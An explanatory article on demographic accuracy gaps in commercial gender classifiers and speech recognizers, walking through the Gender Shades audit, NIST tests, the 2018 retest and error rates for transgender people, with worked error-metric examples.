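# Accuracy gaps between demographic groups in commercial gender classification and speech recognition

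## What gender classifiers and speech recognizers do, and how their errors are counted

Gender classification software assigns a label, usually "male" or "female", to a photograph of a face. Speech recognition software turns recorded speech into text. Companies such as Amazon, IBM and Microsoft have sold both as online services, and outside researchers have tested these services on photographs and recordings for which they already knew the right answers. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) found that products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ mislabelled darker-skinned women far more often than lighter-skinned men. *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) found that the speech recognizers of five American companies had nearly twice the error rate for Black speakers as for white speakers.

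Both studies were audits, meaning tests by outsiders who see only a system's inputs and outputs. How much an audit can establish depends on what the system returns, how the auditors count errors, and how they sort people into groups.

### What goes in and what comes out

Developers use these products through an API, an interface that takes an image or a recording and returns a result. Amazon's face service, Rekognition, is typical. According to its *FaceDetail* documentation page, the service returns the position of a box around each face in an image and a confidence score, from 0 to 100, that the box contains a face. On request, it also returns an age range, a predicted gender, and estimates about beards, glasses and smiles. The gender label has its own confidence score, which is easy to confuse with the score for the box.

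When Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial services in 2017, Microsoft and Face++ returned only a gender label, while IBM also returned a confidence score. None of the three companies documented whether the label referred to a person's sex or gender identity. Amazon now states that its prediction is based on how a face looks in a particular image, so a male actor wearing a long-haired wig and earrings might be labeled female. It tells customers not to use the label to determine anyone's gender identity. Microsoft closed gender prediction to new customers on June 21, 2022 and gave existing customers until June 30, 2023 to stop using it.

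A speech recognizer takes a recording and returns a transcript. Such systems have generally combined an acoustic model, trained on audio, with a language model, trained on text, which estimates which word is likely to come next. An auditor sees only the finished transcript and has to infer which model caused an error.

### Classifying a face and recognizing it

Rekognition's output combines the results of face detection and gender classification. Face detection locates a face in an image. Gender classification then labels that face, which doesn't require identifying the person. Face recognition is a separate task that compares a face with stored images to determine whose it is. The comparison may be one-to-one, as when a phone checks its owner's face before unlocking, or one-to-many, as when an investigator searches a database for a suspect.

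Newspapers have often confused gender classification with face recognition. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) criticizes coverage of Gender Shades for this. It cites the *New York Times* headline "Facial Recognition Is Accurate, if You're a White Guy", although the study did not test face recognition. ITIF's *Note to Press* (2019), from a think tank critical of the audits, made the same complaint about a later *Times* article and added that police do not use software to determine the gender of people they encounter.

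The complaint about terms is right, but the two technologies are less separate than ITIF suggests. Ngan and Grother (2015), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Performance of Automated Gender Classification Algorithms*, tested gender classifiers at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, with sponsorship from the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security. One possible use they listed combines the two technologies by letting a one-to-many search skip everyone of the other gender in the database when the gender score is certain enough. A confident but wrong label would then send the search through the wrong part of the database. They did not present this as a description of police practice.

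NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* now puts identity verification in one programme and the analysis of face images in another. In 2019, NIST reported that a majority of face recognition algorithms differed across demographic groups in how well they matched two images of the same person. Misclassifying a person's gender is a different error, and a company that fixes one does not by itself fix the other.

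### Error rates for faces

Ngan and Grother scored each gender separately. Their female accuracy is the share of all women's images that the software labels female, and male accuracy works the same way. This measure is generally called recall. Subtracting it from 1 gives the subgroup error rate, the share of people in a group whom the system misclassifies. Precision is the share of women among all the faces that the software labels female, or of men among those it labels male.

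The error gap is the difference, in percentage points, between the group with the highest subgroup error rate and the group with the lowest. Much depends on which groups the auditor compares. An intersectional group shares two traits at once, such as being darker-skinned and being a woman, and an invented test of 1,000 people makes clear why auditors look at such groups:

| Group | People | Wrong labels | Subgroup error rate |
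|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter-skinned men | 400 | 4 | 1% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 300 | 6 | 2% |
| Darker-skinned men | 200 | 10 | 5% |
| Darker-skinned women | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |

A company could truthfully advertise this classifier as 95 percent accurate, even though it misclassifies 30 percent of darker-skinned women. Splitting the results by a single trait shows only part of the problem, because the error rate is 9 percent for all women and about 13 percent for all darker-skinned people. The 30 percent error rate appears only when the results are split by both traits, which shows an error gap of 29 points. Overall accuracy also depends on who is in the test. With 250 people from each group and the same subgroup error rates, it would drop to 90.5 percent.

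The same results look better when measured by precision. The classifier labels 364 women and 14 men female, so its precision for that label is about 96 percent, while its recall for women is 91 percent. Precision is of no use for intersectional groups unless men are added to the comparison, because every "female" label is correct in a group that consists only of women. The results table in Gender Shades swaps the names of the two measures. It prints recall under "positive predictive value", the usual term for precision, and precision under "true positive rate", the usual term for recall. The paper's error rates are the ordinary kind, the share of each group that the software got wrong.

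A gender classifier normally computes a score and compares it with a cut-off to choose a label. Most of the algorithms in NIST's 2015 test returned a number between 0 (certainly male) and 1 (certainly female). Moving the cut-off reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. In Ngan and Grother's example of a women-only entrance, a setting at which 99 percent of the people accepted as women were women would also have turned away 10 percent of women. Buolamwini and Gebru objected that the commercial services fixed the cut-off and gave customers no way to adjust it.

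A confidence threshold discards any answer that falls below a set level of certainty, so some people get no label. Amazon's documentation, as ITIF quoted it in 2019, recommended a threshold of 99 percent or more wherever a wrong label could harm the person in the picture. An auditor who scores only the remaining answers will usually find fewer errors than one who scores every answer, so the two figures are not comparable. Missing answers can distort a test even without a threshold. Ngan and Grother left out images for which an algorithm returned no result. This excluded less than 1 percent of images for most entrants, but about 15 percent for one from the research organization MITRE. If such failures are concentrated in one group, the published error rate understates how badly the software serves that group.

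### Word error rate

A transcript can be partly right, so auditors of speech recognition compare it word by word with a transcript made by a human expert. The standard measure is

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

where S is the number of words the machine substituted, D the number it deleted, I the number it inserted, and N the number of words in the human transcript. Suppose that a speaker says "and my mother was a teacher" and the machine writes "and my brother was teacher here":

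| Spoken | and | my | mother | was | a | teacher | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribed | and | my | brother | was | | teacher | here |
| Error | | | substitution | | deletion | | insertion |

That makes three errors over six spoken words, a rate of 0.5, even though four of the six words were transcribed correctly. The rate is higher than the share of spoken words the machine got wrong because insertions count as errors but don't add to N. For the same reason, the rate can exceed 1. If someone says "yes" and the machine writes "yes it is", two insertions over one spoken word give a rate of 2.

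The formula also gives every error the same weight. Dropping "a" counts as one error, and so does replacing "mother" with "brother" or dropping "not" from "I did not take it", which reverses the meaning. Two transcripts with the same error rate may therefore differ greatly in usefulness.

Some apparent errors are only differences in spelling. If the human transcriber wrote "gonna" and the machine wrote "going to", the formula would count a substitution and an insertion, although both mean the same thing. Koenecke and colleagues therefore cleaned the human and machine transcripts before scoring them. They removed punctuation, wrote out numerals, made spellings consistent, and deleted swear words and fillers such as "um", because the five services treated these differently. They also changed "aks" to "ask" in the human transcripts. Some Black speakers pronounce the word "aks", but no service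 spelled it that way, so each instance would otherwise have counted as an error even when the service had recognized the word correctly.

### Sorting people into groups

Buolamwini and Gebru labelled faces by skin type instead of race. They argued that skin colour varies widely among people who identify as Black in the United States, and that racial categories differ between countries and change over time. Another reason was that default camera settings often expose lighter skin better than darker skin. They used the Fitzpatrick scale, a dermatological classification with six types, from type I, pale skin that always burns in the sun, to type VI, the darkest skin, which never burns. To reduce the effect of small labelling errors, they grouped types I to III as "lighter" and types IV to VI as "darker".

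The Fitzpatrick scale is poorly suited to measuring skin tone. It describes how skin responds to ultraviolet light, and three of its six types can apply to people seen as white, which leaves few for everyone else, as Buolamwini and Gebru themselves acknowledged. *Demographic Variability in Face Image Quality Measures* (Kabbani, Raja and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Howard and colleagues that found Fitzpatrick type to be a poor predictor of skin tone and advised against using it for that purpose in computer vision evaluations. A trained practitioner is supposed to assign the type in person, but auditors work from photographs, where lighting can change the result considerably. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* describes 150 photographs of one African American subject. Automated ratings on a six-step scale modelled on Fitzpatrick put most of them between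 I and III before colour correction and between III and V after it.

The main alternative to the Fitzpatrick scale is the Monk Skin Tone scale, which Ellis Monk devised and Google released. It has ten tones and a reference set of photographs for training labellers. Participants in a Google study found it more inclusive than Fitzpatrick and better at representing their own skin. The scale is finer, but its tones are still difficult to assign from photographs. Kabbani and colleagues found no reliable automatic way to do so and labelled 902 people by hand. Neither scale records face shape, hairstyle or make-up, any of which may differ between groups and affect a gender classifier.

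Self-reported race records how people identify, which matters if the concern is discrimination, but it indicates only loosely how they look and even less reliably how they speak. Ngan and Grother had no self-reported race data and used country of citizenship as a stand-in for ethnicity; none of the 14 places they compared was in Africa. Gender labels in audits mostly record perceived gender. Buolamwini and Gebru based theirs on names, titles such as Mr or Ms, and appearance, and sorted everyone into two classes because the products did. Such a test cannot measure how often the software contradicts what people would say about their own gender, and it does not account for transgender and non-binary people.

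For speech recognition, the most important label may be dialect. African American English, which some researchers call African American Vernacular English, is a variety of English that many, though not all, Black Americans speak. It has its own rules and is not a set of mistakes in standard English. Cunningham, Adjagbodjou and colleagues stress in *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers* (2025) that it varies with region, age and gender. Speakers may leave out a form of "be", as in "he a pastor", or use "done" to mark a completed action, as in "it done changed". They may also drop the last consonant when pronouncing a word like "at".

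In the recordings that Koenecke and colleagues examined, most of the dialect features in Black speakers' speech were in pronunciation rather than grammar. A linguist coded 150 excerpts, on average 47 words long, and found about 3.5 features of pronunciation and 0.5 of grammar per excerpt. Much of this speech therefore looks like any other American English when written down. Dividing the number of dialect features by the number of words gives a measure called dialect density. One 13-word sentence with five features scored 0.38, against an average of 0.11. Dialect density can distinguish between speakers who share a racial label, but it weighs every feature equally and depends on what the person counting hears. When two other linguists each recoded ten excerpts, their scores correlated with the first linguist's at 0.92 and 0.74.

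### How researchers test for gaps

Auditors can build a test set or use existing data. Buolamwini and Gebru collected portraits of 1,270 members of six national parliaments because the collections they checked contained few darker-skinned women. Building the set allowed them to balance the groups, but the official photographs they used are easier to classify than everyday ones. Koenecke and colleagues used interviews that linguists had already recorded and transcribed. This gave them natural speech, but auditors who use existing recordings can't control differences in where they were made or with what equipment.

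An audit of either sort can find a gap without finding its cause. Controlled experiments look for causes by varying one trait while trying to hold everything else steady. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* describes a face recognition experiment in which Krishnapriya and colleagues used only photographs of African American men. They took the pairs of different men whom the software scored as most alike, which are the pairs most likely to produce a false match, and compared their skin tones with those in ordinary pairs. The tones hardly differed, which counts against the idea that darker skin by itself causes false matches. The same method can be used to study gender classification, although this result does not apply there.

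Researchers also repeat earlier tests on newer versions of a product. If the test set and scoring stay the same, a repeat can show whether a gap has narrowed, although a company that knows the test may have tuned its product to it. Interviews and other studies of users cover things that error rates don't measure, such as what people do when a speech recognizer keeps getting their words wrong. Cunningham and colleagues reviewed 44 papers on fairness in speech technology for speakers of African American English and similar varieties. Of these, 31 came from machine learning and language processing, 11 from human-computer interaction, which studies users, and two from linguistics.

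## The 2018 Gender Shades audit of Microsoft, IBM and Face++

Joy Buolamwini began the work behind Gender Shades as a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab. According to MIT News' *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems* (2018), her team had built an art installation that let people control projected patterns by moving their heads. The commercial face-tracking software worked unreliably for darker-skinned users, so a lighter-skinned colleague had to demonstrate the installation in public. Buolamwini, who is Black, later ran a photograph of herself through the online demos of several face analysis products. Two detected no face, and two misclassified her gender.

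A single photograph can't show whether a product fails for a whole group, so Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru needed a set of faces with enough darker-skinned women.

### The skew in existing test sets

Researchers usually compared face software on shared collections of photographs. Buolamwini and Gebru examined two of them. IJB-A, which NIST released in 2015, showed 500 public figures, and its makers had aimed for geographic diversity. Adience, from 2014, was a test set for gender and age classification with 2,284 people. One of the two researchers assigned a Fitzpatrick skin type to one picture of each person, leaving out 90 people in Adience whose pictures were too unclear. The table compares both sets with the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, which Buolamwini and Gebru later built.

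| | IJB-A | Adience | Pilot Parliaments Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with labels | 500 | 2,194 | 1,270 |
| All lighter-skinned people | 79.6% | 86.2% | 53.6% |
| Darker-skinned women | 4.4% | 7.4% | 21.3% |
| Darker-skinned men | 16.0% | 6.4% | 25.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 20.2% | 44.6% | 23.3% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 59.4% | 41.6% | 30.3% |

IJB-A contained only 22 darker-skinned women. A gender classifier that mislabelled all of them and nobody else would have been 95.6 percent accurate. Splitting the results by group would have given only a rough error rate for them, because a 30 percent error rate measured on 22 people has a margin of error of about 19 points.

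In her 2017 master's thesis, which contains an earlier version of the audit, Buolamwini suggested two sources of the skew. Women led only 11 of 193 governments at the time, so a collection of public figures tends to contain more men. The makers of Adience took personal photographs from Flickr and used face detection software to find the faces. If the software missed darker faces, those people were left out of the test set.

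### Building the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark

Buolamwini and Gebru used portraits of members of parliament because their identities are known and governments publish the portraits under permissive licences. They chose the three African and three European countries that ranked highest for women's share of parliamentary seats in May 2017. Rwanda led the world with 61 percent, and the others were Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Sweden and Finland. They left out Bolivia, Cuba, Nicaragua and Mexico, which were also in the top ten, because they wanted countries whose populations were mostly at opposite ends of the skin-type scale. The dataset has 437 South Africans, 349 Swedes, 197 Finns, 149 Senegalese, 75 Rwandans and 63 Icelanders.

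Three people, including both authors, labelled each face for gender and skin type. Helen Raynham, a board-certified surgical dermatologist, then decided the final skin types. She worked from photographs, so a label could easily be one step off. The audit merged the six types into "lighter" and "darker", so a one-step error changes a person's group only if it confuses types III and IV. Those two types made up just 17 percent of the benchmark, according to the count in Buolamwini's thesis.

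Merging skin types into broader groups also hides differences within each group. For women with type VI skin, the darkest, MIT News reported error rates of 46.5 and 46.8 percent in two of the three products, well above the rates for darker-skinned women as a whole. Its comparison of these results to random guessing goes too far, because random guessing would also mislabel half of all men, and no product mislabelled more than 12 percent of darker-skinned men.

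A scale from light to dark leaves out hue, and *Beyond Skin Tone* (2023) argues for measuring skin colour along more than one dimension.

### Error rates of the three products

Buolamwini and Gebru tested the products in April and May 2017. They chose Microsoft and IBM for their market share and public demos. Google had no public gender classifier at the time. They added Face++ because earlier research had found that face recognition systems from Asia tend to work better on Asian faces, and they wanted to see whether the same was true of gender classification. They could not test this because the benchmark includes no Asian parliament. None of the three companies identified its training data or published accuracy figures on standard gender classification tests.

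The group sizes below are derived from the published percentages. The other figures are error rates in percent, except those in the last row, which are in percentage points.

| Group | People | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 271 | 20.8 | 34.5 | 34.7 |
| Darker-skinned men | 318 | 6.0 | 0.7 | 12.0 |
| Lighter-skinned women | 296 | 1.7 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| Lighter-skinned men | 385 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
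| Everyone | 1,270 | 6.3 | 10.0 | 12.1 |
| Error gap | | 20.8 | 33.8 | 34.4 |

All three products did worst on darker-skinned women, who made up 21 percent of the benchmark but accounted for 61 to 72 percent of each product's errors. All three also did worse on women than on men, as the algorithms in NIST's 2015 test had. Microsoft and IBM did best on lighter-skinned men. Face++ did best on darker-skinned men, but only by a small margin. Its error rates correspond to about two errors among 318 darker-skinned men and three among 385 lighter-skinned men.

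The table's 6.0 percent error rate for Face++ on lighter-skinned women is probably wrong. Face++ mislabelled 4.7 percent of all lighter-skinned people, or about 32 of 681. Three of the 32 were men, which leaves 29 of the 296 lighter-skinned women, or 9.8 percent. Buolamwini's thesis, which used slightly different skin labels, has 9.9 percent. The correction doesn't change the order of the groups, but it makes Face++ look worse on women in general.

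### The mislabelled rows in the results table

In the original results table, which swaps the names of recall and precision, PPV (positive predictive value) stands for recall and TPR (true positive rate) for precision. Microsoft's results for darker-skinned people make this easy to check. Applying its error rates to the group sizes gives roughly these counts:

| | Microsoft's label: female | Microsoft's label: male | Total |
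|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 215 | 56 | 271 |
| Darker-skinned men | 19 | 299 | 318 |
| Total | 234 | 355 | 589 |

Microsoft labelled 215 of 271 women correctly, a recall of 79.3 percent. Of the 234 faces it labelled female, 215 belonged to women, a precision of 91.9 percent. The original table swaps the two measures, listing 79.2 percent under PPV (precision) and 92.1 percent under TPR (recall). The small differences come from rounding and perhaps from a few faces that received no label.

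The mix-up matters most for Face++. Nearly 99 percent of the darker faces it labelled female belonged to women, but the table lists its PPV for darker-skinned women as 65.5 percent, which would mean that about a third belonged to men. Face++ mainly made the opposite mistake, labelling women as men. Overall it labelled about 820 people male, although the benchmark contains only 703 men. *Are positive predictive values (PPV) a good criterion?*, a later re-analysis of the three products, also found that all three predicted more men than there were, and that Face++ did so the most.

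The table's false positive rates have a similar problem. Buolamwini and Gebru wrote that Face++'s rate for women was more than 13 times its rate for men. Their figure for women, 14.9 percent, is the share of Face++'s "male" labels that went to women. The false positive rate for the label "female" is normally the share of men who received it, which was 0.7 percent. Neither slip affects the paper's error rates.

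### How precise the error rates are

IBM's error rate of 34.7 percent for darker-skinned women corresponds to about 94 of 271 faces. A different set of 271 women would have given a somewhat different result. The usual formula for a 95 percent confidence interval, where p is the error rate and n the number of people, is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For IBM, with p = 0.347 and n = 271, the margin is 0.057, so the interval runs from about 29 to 40 percent. For Microsoft's 20.8 percent, it runs from about 16 to 26 percent. Microsoft's advantage over IBM is therefore too large to attribute to chance. The difference between IBM and Face++ is equivalent to about half a face, which is too small to be meaningful.

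Microsoft's classifier made no errors on 385 lighter-skinned men, which is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1 percent. Chance cannot explain a gap of 20 or 30 percentage points between groups of this size.

These intervals treat the faces as a random sample, which they are not. Politicians differ from other people in age, dress and grooming, and members of one parliament often share a photographer. The formula can't show how well the results would apply to the general public.

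The skin labels matter little for the main result. In Buolamwini's thesis, one research assistant without dermatological training assigned them, and the error rates for darker-skinned women were 19.6 percent for Microsoft, 33.6 percent for Face++ and 34.4 percent for IBM, all within about a point of the later paper's figures. Microsoft's rate for darker-skinned men changed more, from 1.7 percent in the thesis to 6.0 percent in the paper. New skin labels can't fully explain this increase, because Microsoft's error rate for men of all skin types also rose, from 0.9 to 2.6 percent.

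### Did the African photographs cause the gap?

A weakness of the audit's design is that poorer photographs might have produced the whole accuracy gap between darker and lighter faces. Of the 661 African parliamentarians, 86 percent were darker-skinned, and of the 609 European parliamentarians, 97 percent were lighter-skinned, so comparing darker with lighter faces mostly meant comparing African with European photographs. The European photographs tended to have higher resolution and less variation in pose.

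Buolamwini and Gebru tested this by looking at South Africa alone. Its parliament had portraits of comparable resolution to the European ones, with the most consistent pose and lighting of the six countries, and it had both darker-skinned and lighter-skinned members. The error rates, again in percent, were:

| South African members | People | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 154 | 23.8 | 36.0 | 33.1 |
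| Darker-skinned men | 192 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 5.7 |
| Lighter-skinned women | 27 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Lighter-skinned men | 64 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.6 |

The accuracy gap is about as large among the South African parliamentarians alone as in the whole benchmark, so differences between the countries' photographs can't account for most of it. All of Microsoft's errors in the South African subset were on darker-skinned women.

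The lighter-skinned groups are small, though, and the comparison among women depends on just 27 lighter-skinned women. With no errors in 27, the true error rate could still be as high as 13 percent, which is well below the 24 to 36 percent for darker-skinned women. If Microsoft's true error rate were the same for both groups of women, it would have had less than a one in a thousand chance of classifying all 27 correctly. Face++'s reported error rate of zero is doubtful, because the precision figure next to it is possible only if the product labelled two of these women male. Two errors in 27 would be about 7 percent, still far below 36 percent.

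Despite their small number, the lighter-skinned women are a better check on the effect of photo quality than the darker-skinned men. The men sat for the same kind of portraits and were almost always labelled correctly, but that could happen even if the photographs were bad. If a product tends to label unclear pictures "male", bad photographs will cause errors for women and hardly any for men.

The South African test also doesn't rule out every effect of photography. A camera set for lighter skin can underexpose a darker face in the same room, losing detail that the classifier needs. This would happen even among portraits from a single parliament. Conditions in particular countries may also have added some errors. According to Buolamwini's thesis, Microsoft made no mistakes on South African men but mislabelled 5 of the 26 Rwandan men it labelled. Pose and lighting varied more in the Rwandan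 portraits. But all the Swedish portraits had a shadow on the face, and Microsoft got only 3 of 349 wrong.

Another problem is that the Rwandan figure covers 26 men, although the benchmark contains 30. The thesis reports error rates on "detected" women, and its percentages confirm that the count excluded faces without a label. For example, Face++ has an error rate of 28.21 percent for the 45 Rwandan women, which is possible with 11 errors out of 39 but not with any whole number of errors out of 45.

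By the same calculation for the other countries, Face++ returned no label for 39 of the 661 Africans and for only one of the 609 Europeans. Microsoft and IBM each failed to label 24 Africans and almost no Europeans. A customer would have received no answer in these cases, whether the cause was the faces or the photographs. If a missing label counts as a failure, Face++'s failure rate for African members rises from 15 to 20 percent, while the European rate stays at about 5 percent. The published error rates therefore leave out part of the difference between the two continents.

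### What else the test could not measure

The audit reduced gender to two perceived classes and used official portraits, in which people cooperate, face the camera and either smile or look neutral. Buolamwini and Gebru called their sample optimistic and expected more errors on everyday pictures. That is plausible, but the audit didn't test everyday pictures, and overall error could rise without the gap between groups growing by the same amount. The sample also included no one from Latin America or Asia, and no children.

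The companies did not disclose the cut-off at which a score became "male" or "female", so the difference in error rates between men and women is hard to interpret. With a different cut-off, Face++ might have made far fewer errors on women but more on men. The difference between darker and lighter skin is harder to explain by the choice of cut-off. Averaging the error rates of men and women reduces the effect of a bias towards either label, and the averages are still 13 to 23 percent for darker-skinned people and 1 to 5 percent for lighter-skinned people, depending on the product.

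IBM's confidence scores were close to 1 for lighter-skinned people but ranged from about 0.75 to 1 for darker-skinned women. A customer who discarded low-confidence answers might have seen fewer wrong labels, but would have discarded more answers for darker-skinned women than for any other group. The audit counted every label regardless of its confidence score.

All the figures describe the products as they were in the spring of 2017. Companies can replace an online model at any time without the customer doing anything, and a retest in August 2018 found smaller gaps in newer versions of all three products. Outsiders can no longer repeat the test on the original pictures. The Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded, explained in *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades* that European data protection law now covers many of the portraits and that the League would stop distributing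 them. It said it would instead release the products' original responses, which would let other researchers check the arithmetic but not test a new product.

### Skin tone and other possible causes

The audit did not establish why the products failed more often on darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru warned that darker skin alone might not be responsible, since it might go together with face shapes or styles of gender presentation that were rare in the products' training data. Buolamwini's thesis gives hair as an example. A model that has learned to associate short hair with men will mislabel women from a population where women usually have short hair. The errors would then fall mostly on darker-skinned women even if their skin tone did not affect the classification.

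Later authors have often been less careful about the cause of the gaps. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) attributes the failure partly to unbalanced training data, which is a reasonable guess, but the auditors never saw the training data of any of the three products. *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (2020) treats it as a conjecture that a classifier's performance would change if only a person's gender and skin colour changed. Portraits of real people, such as the members of parliament in the audit, can't settle this because no two people differ only in skin colour.

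Buolamwini's thesis contains one piece of evidence about training data. It includes results for a fourth classifier, omitted from the published paper, which was a free research model connected with the Adience photographs. Adience has few darker faces, which could explain why the model mislabelled 37 percent of darker-skinned women and 27 percent of darker-skinned men. But the model also mislabelled 31 percent of lighter-skinned women and only 0.3 percent of lighter-skinned men, even though Adience has slightly more lighter-skinned women than lighter-skinned men. Buolamwini concluded that representation in the training data might not be the only factor.

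## Later tests of commercial gender classifiers

Gender classifiers did worse on women than on men well before Gender Shades. In a 2015 NIST test, Ngan and Grother ran nine algorithms from six developers on 951,766 visa photographs and police mugshots, about half of them of women. Every algorithm was less accurate on women, by 1.8 to 12.5 percentage points. The best, from the Japanese company NEC, labelled 95.6 percent of women and 97.5 percent of men correctly. The algorithm with the smallest gap, from Tsinghua University, was less accurate than NEC's for both groups, at 87.7 percent for women and 89.5 percent for men.

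### Age and nationality in the NIST test

Ngan and Grother suspected that older women accounted for part of the gap. They sorted 243,023 of the visa photographs by age and found that all nine algorithms became less accurate on women past 50, while their accuracy on men hardly changed. The table gives the percentage of correct labels for one algorithm from the German company Cognitec and for NEC's best algorithm.

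| Age | Cognitec, women | Cognitec, men | NEC, women | NEC, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21–30 | 97.3 | 97.9 | 97.3 | 98.7 |
| 41–50 | 92.2 | 99.4 | 96.4 | 98.8 |
| 61–70 | 74.4 | 99.4 | 90.7 | 97.4 |
| 71–80 | 59.3 | 99.5 | 84.1 | 97.0 |

There was almost no gender gap among people aged 21 to 30. Among those aged 71 to 80, Cognitec's algorithm mislabelled four in ten women and almost no men. Some algorithms made the opposite mistake with small children. One from Neurotechnology correctly classified about 90 percent of girls aged ten or under but only 20 percent of boys, so it labelled most small children female. The size of a gender gap therefore depends on the ages of the people tested, and a result for politicians may not hold for younger people.

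Ngan and Grother's test could not show whether race affected accuracy, because they sorted people by citizenship, which is a poor guide to ancestry in a country like Brazil, and compared no African countries. They found that most of the algorithms were least accurate on people from Taiwan and Japan, and the usual mistake with these groups was to label men female. Neurotechnology's algorithm correctly classified 99.5 percent of Japanese women but 63 percent of Japanese men. Ngan and Grother mentioned face shape, sparse facial hair and longer hairstyles as possible reasons but did not test them.

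### The retest of August 2018

Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, reran the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark on August 21, 2018. They tested new versions of the three products from Gender Shades and added Amazon's Rekognition, which Amazon was promoting to police forces, and a product from Kairos, a small American firm whose chief executive had responded publicly to Gender Shades. The table shows error rates in percent and error gaps in percentage points. Some of the 2018 rates are calculated from the reductions that Raji and Buolamwini published.

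| Product | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 | Everyone, 2018 | Error gap, 2017 | Error gap, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 4.1 | 1.6 | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 17.0 | 4.4 | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5 | 6.6 | not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4 | 8.7 | not tested | 31.4 |

All five products still did worst on darker-skinned women and best on lighter-skinned men. But Microsoft's product now made about four mistakes on darker-skinned women, down from about 56 in the 2017 version, while Amazon's made 85. VentureBeat reported that Amazon disputed its result because of the confidence threshold and the version tested.

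The retest also helps answer a question the first audit left open, whether poor photographs of African politicians had caused the errors. Microsoft's new version labeled nearly all of the same photographs correctly, so they must have contained enough information for the task. Poor photographs may still have made the task harder for the 2017 products.

### Did naming the companies cause the improvement?

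Raji and Buolamwini argued that publicly naming the three companies had pushed them to fix their products, while the products of unnamed companies lagged behind. There is good evidence that the audit had some influence. IBM and Microsoft both referred to Gender Shades when they announced their new versions, and accuracy improved most for darker-skinned women, the group the audit had singled out. This second point is weaker than it looks, because the error rate for lighter-skinned men had been below 1 percent in all three products and could hardly fall.

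It is much harder to tell whether the public naming made the difference. The auditors sent their results privately to the three companies on December 19, 2017, and the *New York Times* published them on February 9, 2018. IBM released its new version 66 days after the private notice and two weeks after the article, so it had probably started work before the results were public. Microsoft and Face++ took about six months, so either the notice or the publicity could have prompted them. All three might have upgraded their products that year anyway.

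The comparison with Amazon and Kairos, which are meant to show what happens without such pressure, lacks a baseline because nobody tested them on the benchmark in 2017. Amazon's gap of 31.4 points could have been a large improvement on the year before or no improvement at all. Raji and Buolamwini acknowledged that they could not tell how fast the unnamed companies had improved. They still concluded that the audit had been much more effective at reducing disparities in the named products, which they could not establish without that information. Kairos had also followed the debate closely enough to take part in it, so it was not free of the audit's influence.

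The retest, like the first audit, left out faces for which a product returned no label, so a company could lower its error rate by refusing difficult pictures. The published percentages suggest that IBM and Microsoft did not do this on a large scale. IBM's error rate of 16.97 percent corresponds to 46 mistakes among all 271 darker-skinned women. Microsoft's 1.52 percent fits four mistakes among 263 or 264, so seven or eight women probably received no label. Counting them as errors would raise Microsoft's rate to about 4 percent, still far below its 20.8 percent in 2017.

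The companies could also have tuned their products to the test. The auditors had not given any of them the benchmark, but the paper named the six parliaments, and anyone could collect the portraits from official websites. IBM built a replica and reported a 3.46 percent error rate on it for darker-skinned women, counting only answers with a confidence above 99 percent. IBM's product still made many mistakes on the original benchmark, which suggests the company had not trained it on those faces. Tuning is a more serious concern for Microsoft and Face++ because their results were so good. Raji and Buolamwini raised this possibility and recommended a test on a different set of faces with a similar balance.

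The audit very likely influenced at least IBM and Microsoft, but it is unknown how much of the improvement came from naming them. To measure that, the auditors would have had to test all five products in 2017 and then publish the names of only some, preferably chosen at random.

### Transgender and non-binary people

Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker (2019), in *How Computers See Gender*, started from what people said about their own gender, not from how others perceived it. They collected 2,450 public Instagram photographs, 350 for each of seven hashtags: #woman, #man, #transwoman, #transman, #nonbinary, #genderqueer and #agender. They kept only clear, unfiltered pictures of a single face that was at least three-quarters visible, and ran them through the services of Amazon, IBM, Microsoft and the American start-up Clarifai. The error rates, in percent, were:

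| Hashtag | Amazon | Clarifai | IBM | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| #woman | 0.6 | 4.9 | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| #man | 4.6 | 1.7 | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| #transwoman | 9.4 | 22.6 | 5.7 | 12.9 |
| #transman | 38.3 | 24.0 | 28.6 | 27.1 |

Across the four services, about 30 percent of the labels for trans men were wrong, compared with 2.4 percent for people who used #man. With 350 photographs per hashtag, the margin of error for trans men is about five points, so chance can't explain the difference. Microsoft's perfect score for #woman is uncertain because the published counts are 100 right and none wrong, although there were 350 photographs. Either the count is a misprint or it leaves out most of the photographs.

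Moving the cut-off between "male" and "female" to help trans men would hurt trans women, and vice versa, because when the software is wrong, it labels trans men "female" and trans women "male". Scheuerman and colleagues thought the companies had probably trained their software on few or no transgender people, which is plausible, but they had no access to the training data. The hashtags are also imperfect labels. A trans man may post under #man, and the software uses only appearance, while a hashtag doesn't record whether someone looks the way strangers expect a man or a woman to look.

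Scheuerman and colleagues put the accuracy for the remaining three hashtags at zero without needing a test. The services could return only one of two labels, so every result for the 1,050 photographs of non-binary, genderqueer and agender people was wrong by definition. More training data would not change that as long as the companies offered only those labels.
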